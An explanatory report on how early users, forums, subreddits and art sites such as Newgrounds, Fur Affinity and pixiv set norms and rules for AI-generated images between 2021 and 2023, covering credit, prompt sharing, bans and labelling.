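# How early user communities made rules for AI-generated images before the law did, 2021–2023

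## What were people using to make AI images between 2021 and 2023, and who could set rules for them?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In early 2021 most users were hobbyists running shared code in a web browser. By November 2022 one generator, DALL·E, had more than 3 million users making over 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Laws written for AI images mostly came later. In the meantime, people on forums, chat servers and art sites debated whether users should say that they had used AI (disclosure), whether they could use it to make new pictures in a particular artist's style (style mimicry), and whether they could sell the results, or the prompts and models behind them (resale).

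How much control anyone had over image-making depended a good deal on the tool. Some companies could close a user's account, while others had given away the program itself.

### How the programs work

Developers train image generators on pictures with captions, and they take most of the captions from web pages. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes one very large collection. Its compilers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with alt-text, the short description that screen readers read aloud to people who cannot see the picture. They discarded image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, and ended up with more than 5 billion pairs. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Glaze*, a paper on a tool for protecting artists, that nobody filtered out copyrighted pictures, so the collection contains a great many of them.

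The best-known image generators of 2022 use a method called diffusion. During training, the developers add random noise, like television static, to a picture and give the network the noisy version with its caption. The network predicts the noise that was added, and the training procedure adjusts the network slightly to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. After enough rounds, the network is good at removing noise, and because it trained with captions, it can do so in a way that makes the image fit the words.

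To answer a prompt, the program starts with random noise and runs the network on it repeatedly, using the prompt to guide each pass, until a picture forms. The picture is usually new, but Oppenlaender (2023) notes in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* that diffusion models can also produce near-exact copies of images from their training data.

Early diffusion models worked on every pixel, and training the strongest of them took hundreds of days of graphics-chip time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced this computation in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Their method compresses each image into a much smaller set of numbers, adds and removes noise in that compressed form, and then decodes the result into a full picture. Stable Diffusion uses this method, which is a large part of why it can run on a home computer.

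To make a style model, someone collects pictures by one artist or studio and trains a finished generator a little longer on them, so that it links their common look to a word in the prompt. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, developed a version of this method that hobbyists took up, although their own examples were mostly pets and household objects. They took three to five photographs of, say, one dog, and captioned each with a rare and nearly meaningless word followed by "dog". After about 1,000 rounds of training, the generator linked the word to that particular dog. To preserve its ability to produce other dogs, they also trained it on about 1,000 images of ordinary dogs that it had generated. The training took about five minutes on a data-centre chip.

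Training a model to copy an artist's style takes a few more pictures. Shan and colleagues put the minimum at about 20 works and the average training time at 18 minutes on an old consumer graphics card. One person could do this alone, and a Reddit user did it with the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert. Nobody needed a style model for the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski, because his name appeared in so many image captions that typing it into a prompt was enough.

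### The tools, in order of release

OpenAI announced the first DALL·E at the turn of 2021 but did not let the public use it. In January 2021 it released a version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and outsiders built on it. Ryan Murdock paired CLIP with an existing image-generating network in a program he called The Big Sleep. The network generates an image, CLIP scores it against the prompt, and the program keeps adjusting the image to raise the score. Katherine Crowson then swapped in a more powerful network, and Oppenlaender writes that the result, VQGAN-CLIP, became very popular that year.

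Users ran these programs as notebooks, pages of code with buttons, on Colab, a free Google service that does the computing on Google's machines. *CLIP-Guided GAN Image Generation* (2021) credits the technique to members of an online technology and art community who shared their code this way. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson et al., 2022) found that the overwhelming majority of people who built on its work did so in notebooks. Many users stopped a picture halfway, fixed it by hand and restarted the program, and they considered the result a collaboration with the machine. Google could set terms for Colab as a whole, but no company controlled the generators.

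OpenAI controlled DALL·E 2 much more tightly. It started in March 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and from April added 1,000 people a week, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 20 July it launched a paid version and invited a million people from the waiting list. Under the terms in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy another 115 for $15. Each credit produced four images from one prompt, and users had the right to sell what they made. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September, when 1.5 million people were using the service.

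Midjourney, from a start-up of the same name, opened to everyone in July 2022 as well. Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* reported that people used it through the chat service Discord, where they joined the company's server, typed a prompt into a channel and watched a bot post the picture as it took shape. The Decoder's *Midjourney*, a news report on the launch, listed 25 free prompts, then $10 a month for 200 or $30 for unlimited use. Only the corporate plan, at $600 a year, kept pictures out of the public gallery by default. Other users could easily copy one another's prompts and see whose names they contained.

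Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, and it probably did more than any other release to change who could make rules. The programmer Willison (2022) wrote a week later that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that Stability AI had released the whole thing. Anyone with a good enough graphics card could download the model and run it for free; Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* puts the memory needed at 6.9 gigabytes. People without such a card could try it on a website, also free at first. The licence allowed commercial use but prohibited some other uses, such as breaking the law or generating false information. The software came with a filter for unwanted images, which users could adjust. But when someone ran a copy at home, Stability AI had no account to close and could not see what that person was making.

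NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, added an image generator on 3 October 2022. The generator drew in the style of Japanese comics and animation and cost as little as $10 a month, according to Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*. The launch post, which Dataconomy (2022) carried the same day, said customers could picture their ideas "without limitations". The generator soon affected pixiv, the largest site for art in this style. Kim and colleagues found that about 22% of the illustrations posted there in November 2022 were AI-generated. The share was 4% for comics, in which a character has to look the same from panel to panel. These figures are based mainly on uploaders' own reports, with some automatic checking by pixiv, so the true shares may be higher.

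### Where users met, and who was in charge there

On Discord, whoever opens a server decides who may stay in it. OpenAI's server had over 100,000 DALL·E users by September 2022, and Midjourney's passed 10 million members in under a year, making it the largest on Discord. Oppenlaender describes it as a cultural hub for people learning to write prompts. Midjourney set the rules itself. Its user guide told people to avoid gore, adult content and offensive pictures of public figures, and its software blocked certain words. Vice's reporter could not tell how well these measures would work in practice.

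Reddit is a forum site made up of subreddits, each with volunteer moderators who write its rules, remove posts and ban members. People making AI images met on the subreddit r/MediaSynthesis. In communities like this, they swapped prompts and wrote guides for newcomers. Some compiled catalogues showing how including different artists' names in a prompt changed the picture, so people were imitating artists by name from early on.

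Working artists mostly gathered on the portfolio sites ArtStation and DeviantArt, where illustrators post work to attract commissions, and on pixiv, where people post fan art and original drawings. Pixiv had more than 100 million registered users by 2024. Developers had trained models on pictures from ArtStation and DeviantArt, and in 2022 AI images began appearing on those sites. The company that owns each site decides what to allow, and its interests differ somewhat from those of its artists. Pixiv earns its money from subscriptions, advertising and a 10% commission on what creators sell. Kim and colleagues point out that AI uploads could therefore benefit pixiv if they enlarged the audience, even while drawing attention away from human artists. Stock agencies, which license pictures to publishers and advertisers, also have to consider paying customers, and one of the biggest, Getty Images,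 banned AI-generated pictures outright.

### Norms, rules and laws

A norm is an informal expectation that members of a community enforce on one another through disapproval or exclusion. Giving credit seems to have been a norm among notebook users in 2021. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) records that a popular VQGAN-CLIP notebook credited Crowson as its creator, two people identified by their online handles for modifications and a friendlier interface respectively, and a fourth person for further changes.

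A habit is weaker than a norm, however. Showing that a norm exists requires evidence that people stated the expectation and punished those who broke it. The credits on the notebook show that its users named one another, but it would take a dispute over a copy with the names removed to show that they felt obliged to. The artists who flooded ArtStation with protest images in November 2022 come closer to meeting this test, since Shan and colleagues report that the site was letting people post AI work without identifying it. But the artists punished the site, not the people posting.

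A community rule is a written rule that a community's own moderators make and enforce. A typical example is a subreddit's ban on AI images, which has no force in other subreddits. A platform rule comes from the company or owner running a site and applies to all its users. Pixiv, for example, has uploaders flag AI-generated work and runs detection software to catch false reports. Midjourney's user guide is also a platform rule, even though its readers were in a chat room, because the company wrote it and could remove users. Law applies to people whether or not they have joined anything, and courts and public authorities enforce it. For example, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as Krabacher (2025) summarises it, requires people who put out deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

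Governance lag is the time between a technology coming into wide use and the first binding rules written specifically for it. Older laws that cover the technology do not end the lag.

When image generators came into wide use in the second half of 2022, that older law already covered a fair amount. Copyright protected individual pictures, so a person who used a generator to reproduce protected parts of a particular painting could be liable. Contract law covered what users and companies had agreed to. When three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, one of their claims was that DeviantArt had broken its own privacy policies (Knowing Machines, *Andersen v. Stability AI*). Fraud and unfair-competition law could reach a seller who passed off an AI picture as a known illustrator's work. But these laws generally did not require people to disclose that AI had made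 a picture, as long as they told no lies. It was unclear whether copyright protected style. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* says that it does not protect style as a separate element of a work, but *Copyrighting Style* (Buccafusco, 2025) finds that the American federal courts that have considered the question are about evenly split. It was also unclear whether developers needed permission to train on artists' pictures. In Britain, the High Court in 2025 rejected Getty's claim that distributing Stable Diffusion there was secondary infringement of its photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). In the American artists' case, the hearing that might settle the matter without a trial has moved to 17 February 2027, four years after they sued (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies*).

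## What did the first users of AI image generators expect of one another?

The first users mostly expected credit from one another. People who built on someone else's code named that person, and people who passed on a trick tended to say who had found it. They agreed much less about prompts, which some posted with every picture and others kept to themselves. In the spring of 2022, Midjourney removed that choice for most of its members by showing their prompts to everyone else.

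Nearly all the evidence comes from enthusiasts or from researchers who took part in these communities. It describes common practices well but includes much less about what happened to people who didn't follow them.

### Credit for code and tricks

*Alien Dreams*, a mid-2021 post by Charlie Snell of UC Berkeley on ML Berkeley's blog, describes hackers, artists and researchers swapping code on Twitter. Within a day of CLIP's release, people had found out how to make pictures with it. Ryan Murdock was posting pictures made with one component of the first DALL·E less than eight hours after OpenAI released it.

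Snell put the maker's Twitter handle under nearly every borrowed picture, and often the name of the program too. Snell also credited prompt wording, recording who had found the "unreal engine trick" and where. On a chat server run by EleutherAI, a volunteer AI research group, a user called jbustter had noticed that pictures looked far more realistic if the prompt included "rendered in unreal engine" (Unreal Engine is software for building video games).

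People who adapted code for others also took care not to diminish the original coder's effort. *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2022) reports on six months of watching and taking part, from October 2021 to March 2022, first on Twitter and then in Midjourney. Some members were "porters", who turned a researcher's code into a notebook that anyone could run. For this reason, they often called their own versions "quick", "rushed" or "dirty".

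Users named the tool they had used by tagging their posts #vqganclip or #clipguideddiffusion, and other enthusiasts followed the tags. People in this community were mainly interested in the program, so hardly anyone had a reason to hide it. Disclosure became contentious only when the pictures reached general art sites.

Users credited one another, though, much more than the artists whose work the programs had learned from. Snell credited a "studio ghibli landscape" to the Twitter user who had posted it. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* records that Disco Diffusion, another popular notebook, came with a ready-made prompt for a lighthouse "by greg rutkowski and thomas kinkade". Anyone who ran the notebook unchanged was imitating Rutkowski, a living painter. His name was there as an instruction to the program, and it served as an acknowledgement only if the user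 published the prompt.

The porters' apologies suggest that they felt obliged to give credit, but it is unclear whether anyone enforced this. There is no well-known case from 2021 of someone being excluded from the scene for failing to credit others.

The best-known quarrel over credit came earlier, in 2019, and concerned Ganbreeder, a website where visitors made new pictures by crossing existing ones, including one another's. The artist Danielle Baskin found that another artist, Alexander Reben, had commissioned paintings of pictures from the site, some of which she had made there. It was hard to say who was in the right, since nearly every picture on the site descended from other people's. Visitors used one another's pictures all the time, but here the result was offered for sale under one artist's name. The site later became Artbreeder, which Oppenlaender lists among the tools of 2022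 and which still let users copy and continue one another's pictures.

### Should a prompt be public?

The habit of sharing code only partly carried over to prompts. On Twitter in late 2021, many people posted pictures but withheld the prompts, which nobody could work out from the pictures alone. The research for *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers* ran from October to December that year and had to rely on a fairly small group of users who shared their prompts, including Katherine Crowson. People were most likely to keep prompts secret when they were selling pictures as NFTs, tokens on a blockchain that buyers trade as proof of owning a digital item. Some had a lot of money at stake. The paper *VQGAN-CLIP* mentions pictures made with the program of that name that sold for thousands of dollars.

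The main argument for sharing prompts was that nobody could learn without seeing other people's. Newcomers would not guess the useful phrases. Adding "trending on artstation" improved a picture, and it took the community several months to discover that adding "unreal engine" did too. Each published prompt saved other people some of that trial and error. Sharing was also a matter of fairness, since people who kept their prompts secret had probably learned from people who did not.

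Oppenlaender's work supplies another argument for sharing prompts, because viewers need them to judge skill. From the picture alone, they cannot tell whether its maker worked on it for hours, got lucky on the first try or copied someone else's prompt. Anyone who wants recognition for writing prompts well therefore has to share them.

People on the other side pointed to the work that went into writing prompts. *The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023), the fullest account of that work, reports a survey of 161 people at an American technology company that had built its own image generators, and interviews with 11 heavy users. One read architecture blogs to find vocabulary for prompts, and another used a thesaurus. Some thought of the prompt as part of the artwork, something like its title. One was pleased with "a photo of an owl turning into a croissant. f2.2" (f2.2 is a camera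 setting) but counted a picture of a "bananasaurus rex" as a failure, because the prompt had needed a long explanation of what a bananasaurus was. Another ran the best results through an image search to make sure the generator had not reproduced something from its training data. People who take this much trouble over a prompt could reasonably see copying it as taking their work.

But several of these people gave their prompts away. Five of the 11 wrote prompt templates, which are prompts with gaps for others to fill in. One template began "Audacious and whimsical fantasy house shaped like" and left the object and the place to the next user. Shai Noy, a software engineer with no art training who had made thousands of images, told the researchers that in art "nobody starts from scratch". Many of them wanted to be the first to get a generator to do something new, and for that other people had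 to see it.

This setting was probably friendlier than most, since the participants were colleagues with salaries, and 79% of those surveyed said they used the generators out of curiosity. The findings are therefore weak evidence about people who hoped to make a living from their pictures.

The strength of a claim to own a prompt depends largely on how much the prompt contributes to the picture. Oppenlaender typed in song lyrics, film quotes, emojis and single characters, and got handsome pictures from all of them. If one character is enough, the picture owes more to the program than to the prompt, and a claim to own the prompt looks weak. However, Oppenlaender picked those examples by hand and counts this selection as part of the creative work. One of Chang and colleagues' participants was proudest of a random string that happened to produce something beautiful. It is hard to see how anyone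 could own such a string except by having found it first.

Reddit users found a practical way around the disagreement. On r/StableDiffusion, the subreddit that grew up around Stable Diffusion after its release in August 2022, people could label a picture "Workflow Included" or "Workflow Not Included". The workflow is the prompt together with the settings and any later editing. People could keep their methods private as long as they were open about doing so, and readers who wanted to learn could go straight to the posts that included a workflow. The labels covered only the disclosure of how a picture was made, because everyone there took it for granted that the pictures were AI-generated.

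Other Reddit users shared prompts without any such system. *Generative AI and the Next Stage of Fan Art* (Lamerichs, 2023) describes a 2022 post of *Star Trek* characters made with Midjourney, whose author listed some of the prompt wording in a comment. Users kept sharing prompts in later years. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers about 122,500 posts from 80 creative subreddits, dating from April 2022 to February 2025. Posting a full prompt as an example for others was common enough that the paper treats it as a separate category from posting one to ask for help. The study also found that people talked mostly about how to use the tools well, and that discussion of ethics surged only around high-profile events. Most prompt sharing seems to have been a way to teach one another a craft, rather than a matter of principle.

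### Midjourney puts the prompts on show

Midjourney invited Oppenlaender to try its test version in mid-March 2022, and seeing how it differed from Twitter was a "eureka moment". Everyone's prompts and pictures appeared in the same chat rooms, so a newcomer could learn by scrolling through them.

An undated early user manual, *The Midjourney Web App*, describes a feed on the company's website that showed pictures members had chosen to enlarge. Moving the mouse over a picture showed its prompt. The feed included pictures that people had made in direct messages to the bot, unless they had paid for privacy. Members could follow one another and look at a map that grouped users by the similarity of their prompts. To delete a picture from the gallery, its maker had to go back to the original message on Discord and remove it there.

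Under Midjourney's terms of 28 August 2022, which Heidorn quotes in *Full History of the Midjourney Terms of Service*, anything made in a shared channel was visible to the people in that channel, even if the user had paid for private mode. A later version of Midjourney's *Terms of Service* lets others "use and remix" whatever members post in public.

An early version of Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* also said, "Do not publicly repost the creations of others without their permission." This rule is compatible with members reusing each other's prompts if the picture and the prompt are treated as separate things. A member could change a word in another person's prompt and run it again, but could not post that person's finished picture elsewhere without permission. The picture therefore had more protection than the prompt, which is awkward for anyone who thinks writing the prompt was the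 hard part. It is also unclear how the rule applied to a nearly identical picture made from the same prompt.

Not all members shared the company's view. *The Social Construction of Generative AI Prompts* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 of them. Some worked alone and treated their prompts as their own property, while others collaborated or built on prompts they found. The study describes a fine line between taking inspiration from a prompt and trespassing on someone's ownership of it. These differences are a reason to be cautious about inferring a norm from Midjourney's public channels. The software shared prompts there automatically and privacy cost extra, so the sharing alone is not evidence that members thought they owed it to one another, though many may have liked the arrangement.

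Midjourney's early guidelines also limited what people could make. They called Midjourney an "open-by-default community" and required content to be PG-13, the American film rating for material that may be unsuitable for children under 13. The stated reason was to keep the place welcoming to as many people as possible, which mattered because strangers saw nearly every picture. The rules covered the wording of prompts as well as the pictures, and members who broke them could lose access. The guidelines ended with the sentence "We are not a democracy." The copy quoted here is undated, like the manual, and the company has since replaced PG-13 with "Safe For Work".

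Some rules protected the company more than the members. Midjourney invited people to rate one another's pictures and offered prizes, including $40 packs of computing time, to those who rated many. It used the ratings to improve its model, so its manual warned that people who clicked at random might be banned.

### Subreddits for AI images only

On Reddit, the volunteer moderators of r/midjourney accept only pictures made with Midjourney. The rule is narrower than fans of AI images need, but it makes sense for people who are there to learn, because the same prompt can give quite different results in another program. On r/aiArt, moderators forbid users to question whether a picture was made with AI. That question is a serious accusation on a general art forum, but in a subreddit devoted to AI art it mostly starts arguments.

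Both rules are known only from later studies of Reddit, which displays a community's current rules but not their history, so the rules may well date from after mid-2022. A rule against asking whether AI was used would have had little point in 2021, when people tagged the AI images they posted with the program's name.

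## Why did some art sites ban AI images while others labelled them?

Most sites that banned AI images in 2022 were small ones for people who draw, and their owners wanted to keep them that way. Pixiv, a far larger site, kept AI images and let users filter them out. Most owners gave reasons, but it is hard to say why the same reasons prevailed at one site and not another, because the announcements were short and left out the owners' finances.

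### The bans, from Newgrounds to r/Dune

Newgrounds, an animation and art site dating from 1995, acted first, banning pictures made with Artbreeder in 2021, according to Knight's *AI-generated images are drawing bans from some art communities*. *Online Art Communities Are Banning AI-Generated Works From Their Sites* (Heah, 2022) reports that the site extended the ban to AI-generated art in general in August 2022. The new guidelines named Midjourney, DALL·E and Craiyon (a free generator formerly called DALL·E Mini) alongside Artbreeder.

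Newgrounds' ban covered the Art Portal, its public gallery. Vice's *Furry Fandom Site Bans All AI Art* reports that users could still post AI pictures on their own blogs. They could also use an AI-generated background behind a character they had drawn, as long as they noted which elements came from AI. Newgrounds therefore had both a ban and a disclosure rule, and which one applied depended on how much of the picture a person had drawn.

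At the end of that month, an art competition brought the argument to a much wider public. Jason M. Allen, who runs a tabletop game company, had made hundreds of pictures with Midjourney over the summer. He had one printed on canvas and entered it in the Colorado State Fair's contest for emerging digital artists. The picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won the blue ribbon and $300. Allen posted a photo of it in Midjourney's Discord, and it spread to Twitter. Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*, describes a furious reaction there, with some artists more or less accusing him of cheating.

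Allen had not hidden the tool. He had submitted the work as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", and a spokeswoman for the state department that oversees the fair told Roose that this was adequate disclosure. The category allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology. But the two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, although both said afterwards that they would have given Allen the prize anyway. Naming the tool did little good when the people reading the name did not recognise it. (Allen kept the prompt to himself, as many Twitter users had done the year before.)

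The fair's organisers also allowed AI images, but for 2023 they required entrants to disclose whether they had used an AI generator, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023). Of the 55 entries in the digital category that year, 19 used AI, and one of those took third prize among the professionals. Allen, who entered again, called the requirement a "discriminatory mark".

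Art sites moved faster. On 5 September 2022, three days after Roose's article, Fur Affinity banned AI-generated submissions. The site is a gallery for the furry fandom, whose members draw and write about animal characters with human traits. On 9 September Inkblot, a new site in open beta, announced "no tolerance" for AI art, and the next day it added AI art to its list of content to remove. Inkblot made no exceptions for any generator.

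Judging by the dates, I think the prize made bans easier to announce, but people already wanted them. Newgrounds had acted before the prize, and Fur Affinity's owners did not mention it in their statement. The Decoder's *Image and art platforms ban AI images from DALL-E 2 and co* (2022) does name the prize as one of two events that set off the debate, along with a magazine writer's use of an AI picture in a newsletter.

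The subreddit r/Dune, for fans of Frank Herbert's science-fiction novels, had 233,000 members, according to Vice. Its moderators had been removing AI images one by one for "a number of months" before they announced a written ban in mid-October 2022. Boing Boing (2022) reprinted the announcement. The moderators made the ban public because people kept posting AI images, and they directed anyone who wanted to share AI pictures of *Dune* to a new subreddit, r/DuneAI.

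### What the owners and moderators objected to

Newgrounds' owners wanted to "keep the focus on art made by people" and did not want the Art Portal "flooded with computer-generated art", according to site guidelines quoted by Gizmodo. Flooding is the more practical worry, because a person with a generator can post more pictures in an afternoon than an illustrator can draw in a year, which makes the illustrator's work hard to find. Fur Affinity had already had a small version of this problem with an account that kept posting output from an AI furry porn generator.

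The share of AI images varied widely between sites. A Twitter user whom Heah cites counted 10 AI-generated pictures among the 25 on DeviantArt's front page. On FANZA, a Japanese adult site, 54 illustration collections went on sale on 12 October 2022, and sellers listed 32 of them as AI-made, according to Automaton's *Japanese porn site sees large influx of AI-generated art* (2022). On Reddit, Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* that openly AI-made posts and posts other users suspected of being AI-made together accounted for less than 0.5% of image posts in art subreddits. The openly AI-made posts peaked in August 2022, before most of the bans.

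That figure is probably too low, since it leaves out AI images that nobody admitted to or noticed, and moderators such as those of r/Dune were deleting others before many people saw them. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher for art subreddits to look like FANZA. Some moderators probably banned AI images more because of what they feared, or had seen on other sites, than because of what was in their own queues.

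The moderators of r/Dune gave a different reason. They said many of the pictures were "neat to look at" but counted as "low-effort content", especially next to human-made art. Fur Affinity gave a similar reason when it banned AI images under an existing rule against submissions that lacked "artistic merit".

Effort is hard to judge from a picture, though. Allen made hundreds of images before choosing one, and some of the heavy users whom Chang and colleagues interviewed worked hard on their prompts. A quick pencil sketch may take less time. Two readers of Sonious's report on a furry news site, *Fur Affinity bans artworks generated by artificial intelligence programs*, disagreed about whether the effort had to be in the drawing. One objected that the criticism of AI images was the same snobbery that had once greeted digital art because it came with an undo button. The other replied that a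 human imitator at least spends hours studying, while someone with a generator types a few words.

The Japanese video site Niconico applied the idea of effort only to payment. In October 2022 it excluded AI-generated work from the programme that pays its creators, on the grounds that the programme existed to support creative labour (Morrissy, 2022, *Japanese Art, Content Sites Tighten Policies Around AI-Generated Art*). People could still post and share AI work there, and could earn money from it if AI had supplied only a small part or if they had developed the AI themselves.

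Fur Affinity's owners also objected to how the programs worked. They wrote that generators "sample other artists' work to create content" and that a single picture could draw on hundreds or thousands of other people's pieces. Dragoneer, who ran the site, said on Twitter that AI images were turning up with artists' signatures on them, "maybe even from somebody you know".

The word "sample" does not quite describe the technology, because a diffusion model does not look up other pictures when it generates an image. A scrawl in the corner usually means that many of the training pictures had signatures there, and it may not belong to any particular artist. It is still good evidence that developers trained the program on signed work, and few of the artists had agreed to that, so the complaint about permission stands. The issue also affected this community unusually directly, because the maker of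 the furry porn generator had scraped the training pictures from e621, another furry art site.

One of Sonious's readers compared AI images to tracing, which most furry art communities already treated as unacceptable without the original artist's explicit permission. On this view there was no need for a new norm, because an old one covered the case. Art Fight, an online game in which artists draw one another's characters, reasons in the same way. Art Fight lists AI-generated images under "art theft", along with a ban on using them to design characters. (The present wording names Sora, a later OpenAI product, so it is not the text of 2022.)

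I think the wish to keep a place for human work explains the bans best, and it is simpler than any of these objections. A site could deal with a flood of images by limiting uploads, and it could meet the complaint about permission by accepting pictures from a generator trained only on licensed work. Neither measure would satisfy someone who came to Newgrounds for "art made by people". Fur Affinity's later rule suggests the same motive. As quoted in AlternativeTo's *Anti-AI Art Communities*, it bars AI-generated backgrounds, painting over AI images, and even using one's own art to generate more. The rule is easier to understand as a way of keeping out anything that a person did not draw, though the permission argument can stretch to cover artists who train a style model on their own drawings, because they still rely on a generator trained on other people's.

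### Pixiv's label, filter and rankings

Pixiv published its policy on 20 October 2022, less than three weeks after NovelAI released its generator for anime-style pictures. Pixiv (2022) said that inquiries about AI work had surged and that it had "no plans to ban AI-generated artwork completely". It compared AI with drawing software and 3D technology, and said that such tools could be "a valuable ally to creators". Pixiv was writing its own rules during a governance lag, and it acknowledged that "regulations and ethics discourse haven't kept up with the pace of this transition".

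Pixiv released the new features on 31 October and described them in *We have released new features addressing AI-generated work* (2022). When posting or editing a work, users could tick a box to mark it as AI-generated, and the site then labelled it. Pixiv defined AI-generated work as work in which AI carried out "all or most of the production process". A person who drew a character and had AI fill in the background did not need to tick the box. Newgrounds, which banned AI art, required that same person to disclose the AI background.

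Pixiv also automatically labelled some older pictures that the artist had already tagged as AI-generated. It ignored tags added by other people, which meant a stranger could not put the official label on someone else's drawing. Pixiv did not explain why it ignored them.

Pixiv's filter was an account setting with two options, "Display", which was the default, and "Display fewer". Pixiv did not offer to hide all AI images, and could hardly have promised to, because it relied on uploaders to disclose their use of AI. Everyone could use the filter, including people without a paid Premium membership. Pixiv then introduced separate rankings for AI work, on the website from 1 November and in the app from 7 November, so the most popular AI images no longer competed with human artists for places on the same lists.

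This package dealt with flooding for people who knew about it, but many did not. In May 2023 pixiv said it would make the filter easier to find and act against users who posted large numbers of works in a short time, according to Automaton's *pixiv to tackle the issue of AI art misuse, imitation, data collection* (2023). The package did nothing to help artists who objected to the use of their work in training. Pixiv promised only to keep studying that issue, and it said all of the changes could be revised.

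Labels can also be much harsher than pixiv's. Much depends on what a site shows by default, and pixiv showed everything. *Platform AI Policies*, a research appendix that ranks art sites from the friendliest to AI to the most hostile, lists Cubebrush as one example. Since 2025, Cubebrush has allowed AI content only with a label, and it hides that content from search and its storefronts. The appendix describes such work as "essentially invisible", which is not very different from a ban for someone hoping to find an audience.

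### Why the sites chose differently

The most likely explanation is that the sites had different audiences, though this is an inference. Fur Affinity is "the furry fandom's main independent art site" (O'Furr, 2022, *Fur Affinity bans AI-generated art, but AI has a plot to return*). Many furry artists sell other fans commissioned pictures of characters those fans have invented. If the artists left, other users would have little reason to stay. Pixiv also needs its artists, but it had far more users who came mainly to look, and some of them evidently liked AI pictures. By Kim and colleagues' count, a complete ban in late 2022 would have excluded roughly a fifth of new illustrations.

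Income may also have influenced these choices, though the evidence is weaker. Newgrounds asks users on its *Art Portal* forum page to become supporters for $2.99. Kickstarter backers had funded Inkblot, and its Twitter name advertised a membership drive on the day it announced its zero-tolerance policy on AI images. A site that depends on small payments from artists has a good reason to side with them, and a ban was also an easy way for a new site to stand out from DeviantArt and ArtStation, which had not yet taken a position. Pixiv stood to gain from any uploads that enlarged its audience. However, no owner gave money as a reason, and r/Dune's moderators are volunteers with no income at stake.

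Getty Images, a large commercial company, banned AI images in September 2022 because of unresolved copyright questions, so a site's size alone does not explain its choice. Pixiv used both approaches for many of the same artists. In May 2023 it banned AI-generated work "for the time being" on FANBOX, its subscription service where fans pay creators directly, but continued to host labelled AI work on its main site.

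Japanese law may have mattered too. In 2018 Japan's parliament amended the copyright law to let developers train AI on copyrighted material without permission, as Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022) explains. An argument like Fur Affinity's would therefore have had less legal support in Japan. But Japanese artists were hardly more relaxed about AI. A Japanese company launched Mimic, a service that learned an illustrator's style from uploaded drawings. Critics were so fierce on the first day that its chief executive asked them to stop abusing the artists who had helped test it, so Pixiv's owners could not have thought their users were indifferent to AI.

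Sites within the same country also differed. *Platform AI Policies* records that Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese site for original illustration, banned AI-generated artwork on 22 February 2023. Less than two weeks later Lofter, a broader Chinese site that also hosts photography and fan work, launched its own image generator for making profile pictures. Lofter's artists were angry, and the company removed the tool within two days and apologised. The contrast fits the explanation that a site's policy depended on its audience, though Lofter's retreat shows that an owner could also misjudge its users.

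### Counting the rules on Reddit

A handful of well-known sites cannot show how common each choice was. Reddit provides better evidence because the company let each subreddit decide. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) collected the published rules of subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They started with Reddit's list of public communities with more than ten subscribers and kept those that were mainly in English. To measure change, they compared the 227,737 subreddits that appeared both times.

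There was too much text to read by hand, so the researchers had a language model do most of the labelling. Two of them first read the rules of 100 subreddits and marked whether any rule explicitly covered AI tools or their output. They then gave the model the same task, and its agreement with their answers was only 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one error, the model labelled a meal preparation subreddit's ban on bots as a rule about AI. The researchers added that example to their instructions and repeated the process until agreement reached 0.95, then had the model label the rest.

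| Subreddits with a rule about AI | July 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% (2,278) | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of subreddits with AI rules more than doubled in 16 months, but the great majority still had none. In the full 2024 collection, subreddits with AI rules were much larger, typically with 5,783 subscribers, compared with 354 for those that had rules but none about AI.

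Of the 4,458 AI rules that Lloyd and colleagues found on Reddit in 2024, 55% banned AI content outright and 24% banned it with exceptions, such as fan art that a person had substantially edited. Only 18% required disclosure. A rule could fall under more than one category, but pixiv's approach was in the minority on Reddit. Volunteer moderators may find a ban easier to write and explain, and they cannot build a search filter or a separate ranking, as pixiv could.

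The reasons in subreddits' AI rules differ somewhat from those of the art sites. Low quality appeared in 13% of the rules, inauthenticity in 12%, low effort in 11%, and spam and ethics in about 3% each. Many rules included no reason. Most moderators who did give one were closer to r/Dune than to Fur Affinity. Art subreddits mentioned copyright more often than others, but mainly to insist that people credit artists properly and post original work.

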